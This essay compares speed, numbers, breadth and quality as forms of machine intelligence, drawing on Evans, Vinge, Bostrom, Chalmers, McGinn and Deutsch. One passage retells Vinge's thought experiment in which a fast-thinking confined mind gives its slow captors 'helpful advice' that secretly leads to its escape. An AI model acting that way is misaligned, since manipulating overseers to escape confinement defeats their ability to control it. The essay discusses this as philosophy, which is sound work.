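# Smarter, faster or merely broad: what kind of general intelligence AI might become

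## What the question asks and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as able as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed humans on nearly all of them, though writers differ on whether to compare it with one expert or a large organisation. Superintelligence might follow soon after AGI, as forecasters often assume, but there are other possibilities. A machine with general intelligence might think much as people do but faster, run as a great many unremarkable copies, or be useful for almost any job without being very clever at it.

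In May 2024 the technology analyst Benedict Evans listed several of these possibilities in *Ways to think about AGI*. AGI might be 100 times more intelligent than a person. It might be much faster but no more intelligent, though Evans asks in brackets whether intelligence is "just" about speed. Or it might be hugely useful but no cleverer than a dog.

Evans does think a dog has general intelligence, along with a superhuman sense of smell, much as a calculator has superhuman arithmetic. (The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had used a dog differently in 1993, to ask what a sped-up one would ever understand.) Evans does not discuss how clever real dogs are, which is a question for comparative psychology. He only needs it to be possible for an intelligence to be broad and useful but not very bright.

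### Why Evans leaves the matter open

Evans does not choose between these outcomes because, he argues, no theory exists to guide the choice. Researchers can describe the neurons in a brain and the tokens in a language model (the fragments of text it takes in and produces), but they cannot say what general intelligence is, why people seem to have more of it than dogs, or how the intelligence of either differs from that of a crow or an octopus. They also do not know why large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work as well as they do, or how much better they can get.

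Evans's favourite comparison is with the Apollo programme. Its engineers had theories of gravity and rockets, so given the weight, thrust and fuel of a Saturn rocket, even Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out whether it would reach the moon. With AI, people can see progress but do not know how far away general intelligence is. Evans doubts that asking the experts helps much, since they are uncertain too and a survey would only average their uncertainty.

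This is a good argument against confident dates, but a weaker one against saying anything about the kind of intelligence that is on the way. People ran steam engines for a century before they had a science of heat, and they could still measure how much coal each engine burned. Evans partly grants the point, mentioning that Galileo came before Newton, but he replies that nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and draw the line to where they meet. We don't need to know where they meet to study what kind of intelligence AI might become. Experimenters can take an existing system, let it run for longer, add copies or move it to unfamiliar tasks, and see what changes.

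There is also some tension in Evans's own position. He expects that, by default, AI will follow earlier waves of technology and become more software and more automation. In an interview with Shane Parrish, Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, he calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but only that, and predicts that in ten years it will just be software. His support for this is mostly historical. Excitement about AI has returned every few decades and has each time ended in disappointment. In 1970, by Evans's account, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Yet Evans warns in the same essay that being wrong in the past does not make people wrong now. If no theory allows us to predict superintelligence, we can't derive "just software" from theory either. Evans openly says he prefers the "just software" answer, but his list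 of possibilities is better supported than that choice.

### The comparison with Anselm

The second part of Evans's case is that people can make AGI sound dangerous by building the danger into their definition and assumptions. They might define AGI as equal to people in every way, including awareness and emotions, and then assume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent, that plenty of spare computing power exists, and that the system could escape any controls.

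Evans compares this to Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century proof of God's existence. Anselm defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be thought. A God who existed only in the mind would not meet this definition, because one who also existed in reality would be greater, so God must exist in reality. Evans also gives a blunter version that simply includes existence in the definition. He concludes that the internal logic of such arguments may be strong, and philosophers took centuries to work out what was wrong with it, but nobody can create knowledge about the world this way.

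This objection applies to anyone who treats "far beyond human" as part of what AGI means, but not to people who argue for their premises. Whether more computing power makes a system more intelligent, and by how much, is an empirical question, as is how much spare computing power exists. An argument that rests on unsupported premises of this sort is incomplete, which is a different fault from Anselm's, and evidence can repair it.

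Whether Evans's dog-level machine counts as AGI also depends on the definition. If AGI means a system about as able as a typical person, then a machine no cleverer than a dog is not AGI, however useful it may be. Evans uses the term more loosely, for anything with general intelligence. He also suspects that its meaning will shift. When Mark Zuckerberg talked about Meta's Llama 3 model, Evans noticed that he described general intelligence as arriving in stages, and wondered whether people would call some later model mere software. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepts that very powerful AI is possible but is not convinced that AGI is a well-defined concept. He sees a continuum rather than the threshold that others see.

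### The remark about the universe

Evans supports his list with a remark he credits to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: even if the universe has a purpose that people could in principle discover, there is no reason to assume in advance that it must be interesting. Evans adds that God might be real but boring, and might not care about us. In the same way, nobody knows what kind of AGI they would get.

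Evans gives no source. The closest text is Berlin's *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), a lecture he gave in Turin when he received the first Senator Giovanni Agnelli International Prize. Berlin argued that the great human goods conflict with one another. Total liberty for the powerful is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and rigorous justice can be incompatible with mercy. He concluded that a perfect society is incoherent even as an idea, and that we can only compromise and maintain an uneasy balance that needs constant repair. Berlin expected his audience to find this a little dull. He replied in the last paragraph of the text that The New York Review of Books printed on 17 March 1988, quoting an unnamed "eminent American philosopher of our day" who saw no a priori reason to suppose that the truth, "when it is discovered, will necessarily prove interesting". Berlin added that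 it may be enough if it is the truth.

In this lecture, Berlin spoke of truth, not the purpose of the universe, and he attributed the remark to someone else.

The "somebody" was probably the pragmatist philosopher C. I. Lewis, though he does not seem to have written the sentence as Berlin quotes it. Wolfson College, Oxford's *Untraced Quotations* lists it under Lewis's name and calls it "apparently" Berlin's improvement on a sentence from page 339 of Lewis's *Mind and the World-Order* (1929). Lewis wrote that if the truth should be complex and somewhat disillusioning, it would be no merit to replace it with a "more dramatic and comforting simplicity". He was giving advice about what to do with a disappointing truth, whereas Berlin's version is about what to expect before anyone has found the truth.

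The link between the two is the word "dramatic". Berlin wrote in a talk on utilitarianism, probably from 1937, that there is no a priori reason to expect the truth, when found, to be dramatic. He didn't name anyone as the source. By 1988 "dramatic" had become "interesting". The catalogue takes the early version as apparent confirmation that Lewis was the source. That seems right, but it is an inference from one shared word and a similar thought.

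The version about purpose is harder to place. Nothing like it appears in Wolfson College, Oxford's *Quotations from Isaiah Berlin*, but that is weak evidence, because the collection is only a selection of his sayings and Berlin was a famous talker. The nearest match, in the college's *Quotations by Isaiah Berlin*, is a line he liked to borrow from the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, that history has no libretto and if it had one it would lose all interest and become boring. That line connects a script for the world with boredom, and Evans or someone before him may have combined the two sayings, though this is a guess. Berlin himself was dismissive of cosmic purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin*, he gave the belief that everything exists for a purpose as an example of a basic concept that had proved transient. He could still have granted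 the idea for the sake of argument, as Evans's "even presuming" suggests. Unless a text turns up, the remark about purpose rests on Evans's report.

Evans's argument is just as strong with the better-documented version. People may find that the truth about machine intelligence is dull. They have some reason to remember this, because interesting ideas have an advantage whether or not they are true. Another remark attributed to Berlin is that academics and commentators care more about whether ideas are interesting than whether they are true. *Are ideas interesting, or are they true?*, by brenocon, reproduces it from a paraphrase in the New York Times Magazine. Alfred North Whitehead, the British mathematician and philosopher, even recommended something similar. The paper *Interestingness* (2009) starts from his sentence that it matters more for a proposition to be interesting than to be true,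 since truth is important because it adds to interest. A machine that thinks thoughts beyond human reach makes a better story than one that does the accounts overnight, which may help forecasts of it spread but doesn't make them more likely to be right.

### Two senses of "interesting"

An AGI could be interesting because it had ideas that people could not have had, or because its concerns engaged us, as those of a friend or a character in a novel do. Evans's boring God who does not care about us would not be interesting in the second way, but might still know a great deal that no human could work out.

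Ordinary cases also show that either can exist without the other. A dog's concerns can engage its owner for fifteen years, though the dog never has an idea that is beyond the owner. A program that found a new proof but cared about nothing would offer people a new idea but have no concerns to engage them.

Research can take up the question of whether an AGI would be interesting only if "interesting" means having new ideas. Other people can check a proof or a design, look up whether anyone had it before, and find out how long specialists had been trying. It is harder to show that nobody could have thought of it, because that requires judging what people would have done with more years or more colleagues, but one can still say what would count for and against it. If "interesting" means having engaging concerns, it is unclear what a test would measure. A survey might show that many people find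 a chatbot fascinating, but people differ in what fascinates them, so the result would reflect their tastes at least as much as the chatbot itself. It would also leave open whether the chatbot has concerns at all.

### A baker's four ways to improve

Evans's phrase "100x more intelligent" makes intelligence sound like a single quantity. A baker who makes forty decent white loaves a night can help separate the different things the phrase might mean.

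The baker becomes faster by learning to make the same forty loaves in an hour. An AI system's speed is how quickly it does thinking that a human could also do.

If the bakery hires thirty-nine more bakers, it makes far more bread by morning, though no baker works any faster. This is a gain in numbers, meaning how many copies or agents work at once and how well their work adds up. Work doesn't always add up fully, since forty bakers can fill forty ovens but can't finish one loaf forty times sooner. Evans's list leaves out numbers, which is a real gap because software is much easier to copy than a person.

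If the baker adds rye, bagels and croissants, none of them better than decent, the baker gains breadth. Breadth, which some writers call generality, is the range of different tasks a system can handle, however well or badly it does each. Evans's dog-like machine has one superhuman talent but otherwise little besides breadth.

The remaining case, better bread, is the difficult one. If the new loaf is better because the baker lets the dough rest for an extra day, the improvement comes from time, and any competent baker with a day to spare could match it. If it is better because the baker uses a thermometer, the improvement comes from an ordinary tool. The word "quality" is best kept for ability that extra time, copies or ordinary tools could not in practice replace. The baker has it if a hundred ordinary bakers with a year and a well-equipped kitchen would still not arrive at that loaf. The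 words "in practice" are needed because bakers who tried recipes at random for a million years might eventually hit on the loaf, and nobody would call that a substitute for the baker's ability.

A system's profile consists of its speed, numbers, breadth and quality. Profiles can be lopsided, and researchers call a system jagged if it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look no harder. Cowen's continuum therefore needs a small amendment, because there are several continua and a system can move far along one while hardly moving along another.

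In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work for long stretches on their own or in large teams, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. A finished programming job is not enough to show whether the AI succeeded through speed, numbers or quality of thinking. It is evidence of speed if the skilled person would have produced the same program by the following evening. If the job would have taken a large group of such people, the number of AI systems working on it could explain the result. The job is evidence of quality only if that group would have failed even with months to work on it.

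## From 1965 to 2014: faster, more numerous and better minds told apart

Writers on machine intelligence took about fifty years to distinguish between faster, more numerous and better minds. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", but he did not specify in what way it would surpass them. A machine that matched the cleverest person's thinking but did a year of it in a morning would seem to qualify, as would one that worked at an ordinary pace but had ideas that no person could reach.

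Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design still better ones, and leave human intelligence far behind. But a machine that is merely fast would design the same things as human engineers, only sooner, so its designs would surpass human intelligence only if human engineers would also have managed this, given enough years.

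When Good discussed speed, he mostly meant hardware. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", with many parts working at once. He noted that whales have more neurons than people, so perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. His remarks on chess came closer to the question of quality. He wrote that the machine has the advantage in speed and accuracy, and the human player in imagination. But many ideas that require imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, so a program with enough routines might look imaginative even to its programmer. If this is true outside chess, some of what people take for quality may be speed applied to a good stock of routines.

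### Weak and strong superhumanity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a March 1993 symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vernor Vinge (1993) drew the line that Good had not. He was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year in the house would pass in about half a minute of the captors' time. Over some years, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

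He called this form of superintelligence, a human-equivalent mind run fast, "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a higher clock speed. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, so he offered an analogy. Suppose someone ran a dog's mind at very high speed. Would a thousand years of doggy living, he asked, add up to any human insight? (At the prisoner's speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours.)

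Vinge added in brackets that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before running it at high speed. A revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits this remark, which is a pity, because it suggests where strong superhumanity might come from. The rewired dog thinks differently from the original, though no faster at the same clock speed.

Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence had only the weak kind in mind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the future. He also expected a fast mind to run out of new things to do. He wrote, most plainly in the revised version, that a mind that stays at the same capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years.

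### What a speed-up can add

To make the distinction precise, suppose a mind at its normal speed would need time t to solve a problem, where t is infinite if it would never solve it. A mind running s times faster needs t/s. In a period T it can therefore do exactly what it would otherwise have done in a period sT.

A mind sped up 1,000 times would take a little over seven months to solve a problem that would otherwise have taken it 600 years. A problem that would have taken it 50,000 years would still take 50, and solving it within one year would require a speed-up of 50,000. If the mind would never have solved the problem at its original speed, no finite speed-up would help.

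Quality is what a problem still needs when s is as large as is practical. The 50,000-year problem needs quality if engineers can manage only a thousandfold speed-up, but not once they can manage fifty times that. Better hardware can therefore turn a question of quality into one of speed, which the definition of quality allows by including the words "in practice".

The formula holds only if everything the mind depends on speeds up with it, including its memory and any experiment it has to wait for. It also leaves out the number of minds. If n copies work at once, they do at most n times as much thinking in the same period, and they reach that maximum only when the work divides perfectly between them.

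### What the dog argument proves

Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at very high speed is a counterexample to the claim that speed is always enough. Nobody has run the experiment, so the argument relies on what people already believe about dogs, but that belief is reasonable. A dog cannot write down a result or even state most of the problems people work on, and there is no obvious reason why extra years would change that.

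To establish that people are in the dog's position, Vinge would also need to show that minds could exist that exceed ours as ours exceed a dog's, and that human thought would never reach their insights however long it ran. The analogy illustrates these claims but doesn't support them. Someone could accept everything Vinge wrote about dogs and still hold that people have crossed a threshold beyond which they need only time and memory to reach such insights, a claim called universality. Even then, a better mind could have quality in the practical sense if people would need too many years to catch up with it.

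In *Genius dogs*, a half-joking email, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) described a way to get genius from dogs without rewiring their brains. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, and Bostrom thought poodles could too. A trainer would spend a few months teaching twenty of them to respond to coloured lights with a push of the paw, then copy their brains into an enormously powerful computer. There the simulated dogs would run back and forth along a simulated tape, carrying out the simple instructions written on it. Bored dogs make mistakes, but they do not all get bored at the same moment, so the majority's answer would count and any dog that disagreed would get an electric shock. If the tape held a program for general intelligence, the dogs together would perform feats of genius.

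The program supplies the intelligence here. Twenty switches could do the poodles' job, and no poodle would understand a theorem it had helped to prove, so Vinge's answer about doggy living still holds. But Bostrom's kennel gives a reason to take the aside about rewiring seriously, since very simple parts can support a high level of thought if someone organises them well enough. It also explains why the definition of quality mentions only *ordinary* tools, which include scrap paper but not a ready-made program for superhuman intelligence.

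Bostrom applied the same reasoning to people. He thought a sped-up human who followed the right program could be a superintelligence, and guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise. He did not discuss whether this person would understand the results better than the poodles would.

### Replies in the 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on the "singularity", Vinge's term for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the old models of the future useless. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Good was invited but did not comment.

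Hanson made the objection most relevant to the dog example. By Vinge's account, he argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had also come to find a more level-headed picture of superhumans plausible. The self-aware part of such a being might be no deeper than a human, while the processes beneath it coordinated vast amounts of information, so that it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

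This was a larger concession than it may seem, because people could talk to such a being and follow its decisions in outline. It could still be superior in quality if no amount of human study would reproduce its intuitions. But we would not be like dogs to it, since a dog can't discuss anything with its owner.

Two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, and the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) contain several useful refinements. Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly does not understand human society but still avoids large animals, which is a limited kind of successful prediction. People might likewise predict some of what a superior mind would do without being able to think its thoughts.

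In the same discussion, Vinge applied his distinction to uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He wrote that speeding them up would give "only weak superhumanity". The uploads would not become much greater within themselves, and even if immortal they would stay within the limits of their original design. To the outside world, however, a form of superhumanity would exist. According to Vinge's summary, Max More, another of the thirteen, found human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote.

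Damien Sullivan thought that people had already created something superhuman by organising ordinary minds. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies design and make them. A chief executive's decisions rest on more prior thinking than any individual could do. Companies gain this ability through numbers and organisation, without their people becoming cleverer. Sullivan concluded that linking brains directly might make such groups more efficient but would not much change the type of process.

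Hanson was more interested in how speed would affect the world. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress gets faster as the processors involved get faster, and he raised two difficulties. Progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that many factors influence progress and that the world's computers might still have been too weak to matter. Hanson's examples are good evidence that speed isn't the only thing that drives progress, but weaker evidence about fast minds, because the fast processors of 1998 could not do an engineer's thinking.

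### The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats the distinction more formally in *The Singularity*, separating Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, from a "speed explosion", in which they design faster ones. He credits the argument for the second to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Suppose that designers double computing speed every two years, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

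Chalmers regards the two explosions as logically independent, so either could happen without the other. He also combines them in an example where each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, a day and a half before the four years were up, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers says the laws of physics would keep both speed and intelligence finite, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the limit.

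In this example, "twice as fast" is easy to define, but "10% more intelligent" is hard to define. Hanson made a similar complaint in 1998, writing that he couldn't tell how Yudkowsky thought improvements in "quality" would scale. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure assigns every system an intelligence value, though he admits that people might question this. His definition of superintelligence relies heavily on this assumption, since it requires a machine to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

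Hanson also doubted the arithmetic of the speed explosion. He believed that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over half a century without a matching fall in the time each doubling took. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. But Hanson's evidence is about adding engineers, which is different from making them faster. A hundred engineers may get in one another's way or wait for the same result, problems that one engineer working a hundred times as fast would not have.

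Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. So Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner is a superintelligence in Vinge's terms but not in Chalmers's. The difference is partly a choice of words, but it affects testing, because Chalmers also proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour. A fast system will perform better than a slow one in any test with a deadline. To keep speed out of the measurement, an examiner would have to let each system work until more time stopped helping.

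In *Can intelligence explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter set out to extend Chalmers's analysis by asking what participants in an intelligence explosion and ordinary human observers would each experience. He imagined an "inward explosion", in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer with a whole society living inside it. In a passage that Hanson reproduced in his blog post *Hutter on Singularity*, the society's affairs soon become too fast for outsiders to comprehend, and the two groups can interact intelligently only briefly.

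The inhabitants might not notice this. If every thought and clock in their world runs a million times faster, they have as many thoughts per day as before, by their own calendar. They see the outside world slow down. An outsider who takes a minute to ask a question keeps them waiting almost two years of their time.

Outsiders could therefore lose touch with a society even if nobody in it had an idea beyond human reach. They might be able to understand every page of its history but not read it as fast as the inhabitants wrote it. From a distance, this would look much like the incomprehension that Vinge expected from strong superhumanity. Outsiders could tell the difference only by studying a single piece of the society's work, without time pressure, to see whether they eventually understood it.

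### Bostrom's three forms and their reach

Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff had also discussed a rapid increase in the number of artificial researchers, which might be called a "population explosion". Bostrom gave the number of minds a more prominent place in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Katja Grace summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, for an online reading group she ran on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects that interact, and its designers can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it need not be better or faster at what they can do. Bostrom explained this form by comparing humans with other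 animals, and people who have certain cognitive abilities with people who lack them.

Bostrom wrote that the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning that each suits different tasks. A collective, for example, does best on work that its members can divide up and do at the same time. But he argued that all three have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A society of fast minds could spend its extra years designing a better mind, which could then design faster computers.

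This claim is plausible for minds that start at about the human level, but it is not true of fast minds in general. A speed-up helps a mind design a better one only if it would eventually have succeeded without the speed-up, and Vinge's dog would not have. Nobody had shown by 2014 that people would, although evolution gives some reason to think so, since it produced human minds from simpler ones without any understanding.

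Minds with equal indirect reach may also need very different amounts of time for the construction. If human-level designers needed 10,000 years to invent a mind of higher quality, a thousandfold speed-up would cut that to ten years, and a tenfold speed-up to a thousand. Forecasters should therefore look mainly at direct reach to learn what the first AGI will be like, and at indirect reach for what might come later.

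Grace accepted collective intelligence less readily than the other two forms. She too compared gains in intelligence to those a baker might make, and suggested that collective intelligence "appears to be a means" to being faster or doing better things. A collective needs tasks that its members can divide, usually loses more effort to communication, and can't finish a single unit of work as quickly as a comparable fast mind. Grace inferred that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. In her example, someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one.

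Grace considered the reply that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. Many human groups do have this advantage, but she did not think it was inherent to collectives, because one fast system could try the different approaches in turn. Yudkowsky's paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, which he announced in *New report*, likewise treats the returns on faster thought separately from those on more thought in parallel.

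Readers of Grace's post disagreed about how much adding researchers speeds up discovery in practice. Phil Goetz used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, which he thought could not absorb most of what scientists produce. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had been far harder than the one before. The decline fits both explanations, so we can't use it to work out how much a large number of artificial researchers would achieve.

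Grace's objection seems right about abilities. A single mind that runs a thousand times faster and has enough memory can imitate a thousand equally able copies by working on each one's task in turn, but the copies cannot imitate the fast mind when every step depends on the one before. A system's profile should still record the number of copies separately from speed, because anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of a program, while making one copy run a thousand times faster may be more than any engineer today can do.

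## From 1989: whether a human with enough time could understand anything

Vinge's sped-up dog shows that extra time does not help every mind, but it does not show whether humans have similar limits. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) that some questions are probably beyond human understanding, because every evolved mind has blind spots. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough speed and memory, both of which technology can supply.

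In the strictest sense, quality would be a machine's ability to do things that people could not do even with unlimited time and paper. Such quality is possible on McGinn's view but not on Deutsch's.

### McGinn's blind spots

McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and people grasp things that a monkey presumably cannot, such as what an electron is. McGinn sees no reason to expect the series to end with a mind open to everything. Brains, like bodies, are biological products, and each kind suits some tasks better than others.

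One of his examples is a mind that works as David Hume thought ours did, with every idea a copy of some sense impression. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, because it has never perceived one, so it could never explain anything that has to be explained in terms of atoms. It might still notice that there was something to explain, but it would never find the explanation, even though atoms would still exist.

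McGinn credits the general view to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which systematically elude them.

McGinn's own candidate for a mystery is how brains produce consciousness. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. To understand the theory, we would have to grasp what that experience is like, and McGinn thinks nobody can do that without having had it. So it seems that we couldn't understand the theory either.

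Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn runs together two meanings of "understanding". One is having a true theory of some part of the world, and the other is feeling that a theory makes sense. People can have either without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy makes sense but is false. Physicists use quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately, though hardly anyone can picture one particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's evidence shows only that people are baffled. Scientists might still find the true theory of consciousness, even if it never feels right to us.

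I find this convincing against most of McGinn's case, and the bat argument also looks weak, since a theory might explain an experience without letting anyone imagine it. But Vlerick and Boudry do not claim to have shown that human minds can understand everything, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle the matter by example. Anyone who could state a supposedly closed theory and tell that it was true would show that it was not closed. At most, we could expect to notice a question that keeps puzzling us, but a hard question whose answer we could understand would look the same.

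Their distinction also suggests a case that neither McGinn nor Deutsch has in mind. People might one day check a machine's theory, predict with it and build things with it, even though none of them finds it intelligible.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch founded the field of quantum computation, and his argument starts from Alan Turing's work on ordinary computation in the 1930s. Turing described what computer scientists call a universal machine, which can do whatever any other computing machine does if it is given a description of that machine. It needs only a few basic operations, a tape to write on and enough time.

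Deutsch set out his position in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has restated it since. Put together from several places, it runs roughly like this:

1. A computer program can in principle emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone likes. Deutsch takes this from the laws of physics, in an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School. Brains are physical objects, so thinking is a form of computation.
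2. Any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
3. Human brains are universal. Deutsch's evidence, in the podcast interview Sana's *David Deutsch*, is that people can simulate Turing's machine by doing mental arithmetic.
4. The only limits that hardware places on human thought are therefore speed and memory, and people can extend both with the same technology that an AGI would use.
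5. Understanding also takes the right software, and people already have it.

Support for the last premise comes from a passage in the 2011 book, which the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we still couldn't understand with that help, he thinks, Rees is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch considers this an appeal to the supernatural, and argues that if we accept it, we had no reason to give up the myth of Persephone.

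In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch responds to the objection that some ideas might need a special organ that our brains don't have. He argues that whatever part of the brain is responsible for love or mathematical insight is connected to the rest by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person born without that part could have one fitted.

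This is a good reply, but it changes the claim, because needing a new part is different from needing more time. If "human" includes people with any additions engineers can devise, it is almost trivially true that humans can match any machine, since they could add that machine to themselves.

### Following the steps without getting the point

Bostrom's poodles could carry out a genius-level program without understanding anything it proved. People could also carry it out by mental arithmetic without understanding it, so our ability to simulate any computer does not show that we can understand whatever the computer understands.

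One reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that, with an endless notebook and endless time, they could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the fast-growing Ackermann function that is far too long to write out in the observable universe. But they would not understand the result in the sense of fitting it into a picture of the world. Another reader makes the same point with John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions.

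Deutsch can accept all this. He distinguishes computing from understanding, so he needs the premise about software as well as the one about hardware. In his 2011 book, he allows that there might be levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, though he tentatively assumes there are none.

But Deutsch's view of apes shows that hardware does little to determine what a mind can understand. He told Patel that someone could program an ape with a fully human intellect. It would take intricate changes to the ape's neurons, and he thinks it would be highly immoral, but he guesses that the ape's smaller memory would not prevent it. If so, apes already have most of the hardware they need to understand quantum theory, yet none of them understands it, and none would by thinking for longer. Human brains might likewise be able to run some better program that people would never develop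 by themselves.

The remaining claim is that our software is already good enough, and the argument from Persephone gives it little support. A world that only some minds can explain is still explicable. For example, electrons were not supernatural when the only minds around were monkeys, which could not understand them.

Deutsch has a better argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch infers that anything that thinks must create explanations in fundamentally this way. He adds that, without running an AGI, nobody could prove from its initial state what it would never think. Presumably he would say the same of a person. But the lack of a proof that a mind will never have some idea doesn't show that it will have it, and two minds that both guess and criticise may come up with very different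 guesses.

The history of science is probably the best evidence on Deutsch's side. Our ancestors' brains evolved to cope with campfires and one another, and the same kind of brain later produced quantum mechanics. Vlerick and Boudry point out that many good theories overturned common sense. If human understanding had limits, we might have expected to reach them well before the twentieth century. I give this a fair amount of weight, but not too much, because the record consists of things people managed to understand. Anything we cannot understand would be missing from it, or would appear as a question we have not answered yet.

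### How much time is enough

Deutsch readily admits that "any" does not quite mean any. He mentioned to Patel that there are travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, that people could not solve in the age of the universe. With 25 cities there are about 3 × 10²³ possible round trips. A person who checked one per second would need about 10 million billion years, roughly 700,000 times as long as the universe has existed. (There are much cleverer methods than checking every route, but they also become hopeless for a person as the number of cities grows.)

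In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts something close to Deutsch's conclusion, though he admits that understanding might take a long time. He doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Finite automata are very simple computers with a fixed amount of memory, and Turing machines can do things that they cannot. Aaronson writes that we know there are no machines as far beyond Turing's as his are beyond finite automata, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, only slower or faster. So people could understand a history made by superhuman machines by "playing it in extreme slow motion".

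He has also put this as a conjecture: for every AI that could physically exist, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He added that k could be around 10²⁰. One second of the AI's thinking would then last about 3 trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe. Even if k were only a billion, one second would last almost 32 years.

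A defender of universality can reply that we don't need to follow every step of the machine's reasoning to understand its results. Students learn in a year or two the calculus that mathematicians took generations to work out, because others have since removed the mistakes and found shorter explanations. A machine trying to explain its results could presumably do the same for us, and then k would greatly overstate how long we need. Some results may have no short explanation, but at least some of the important ones probably do.

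I think this reply is right and shows why universality matters less for AGI than it first appears to. Following an explanation is much easier than finding one. Suppose a machine found in a week what the world's physicists would not have found in ten thousand years, then explained it to them in an afternoon. That would be consistent with universality, and the machine would still have shown quality.

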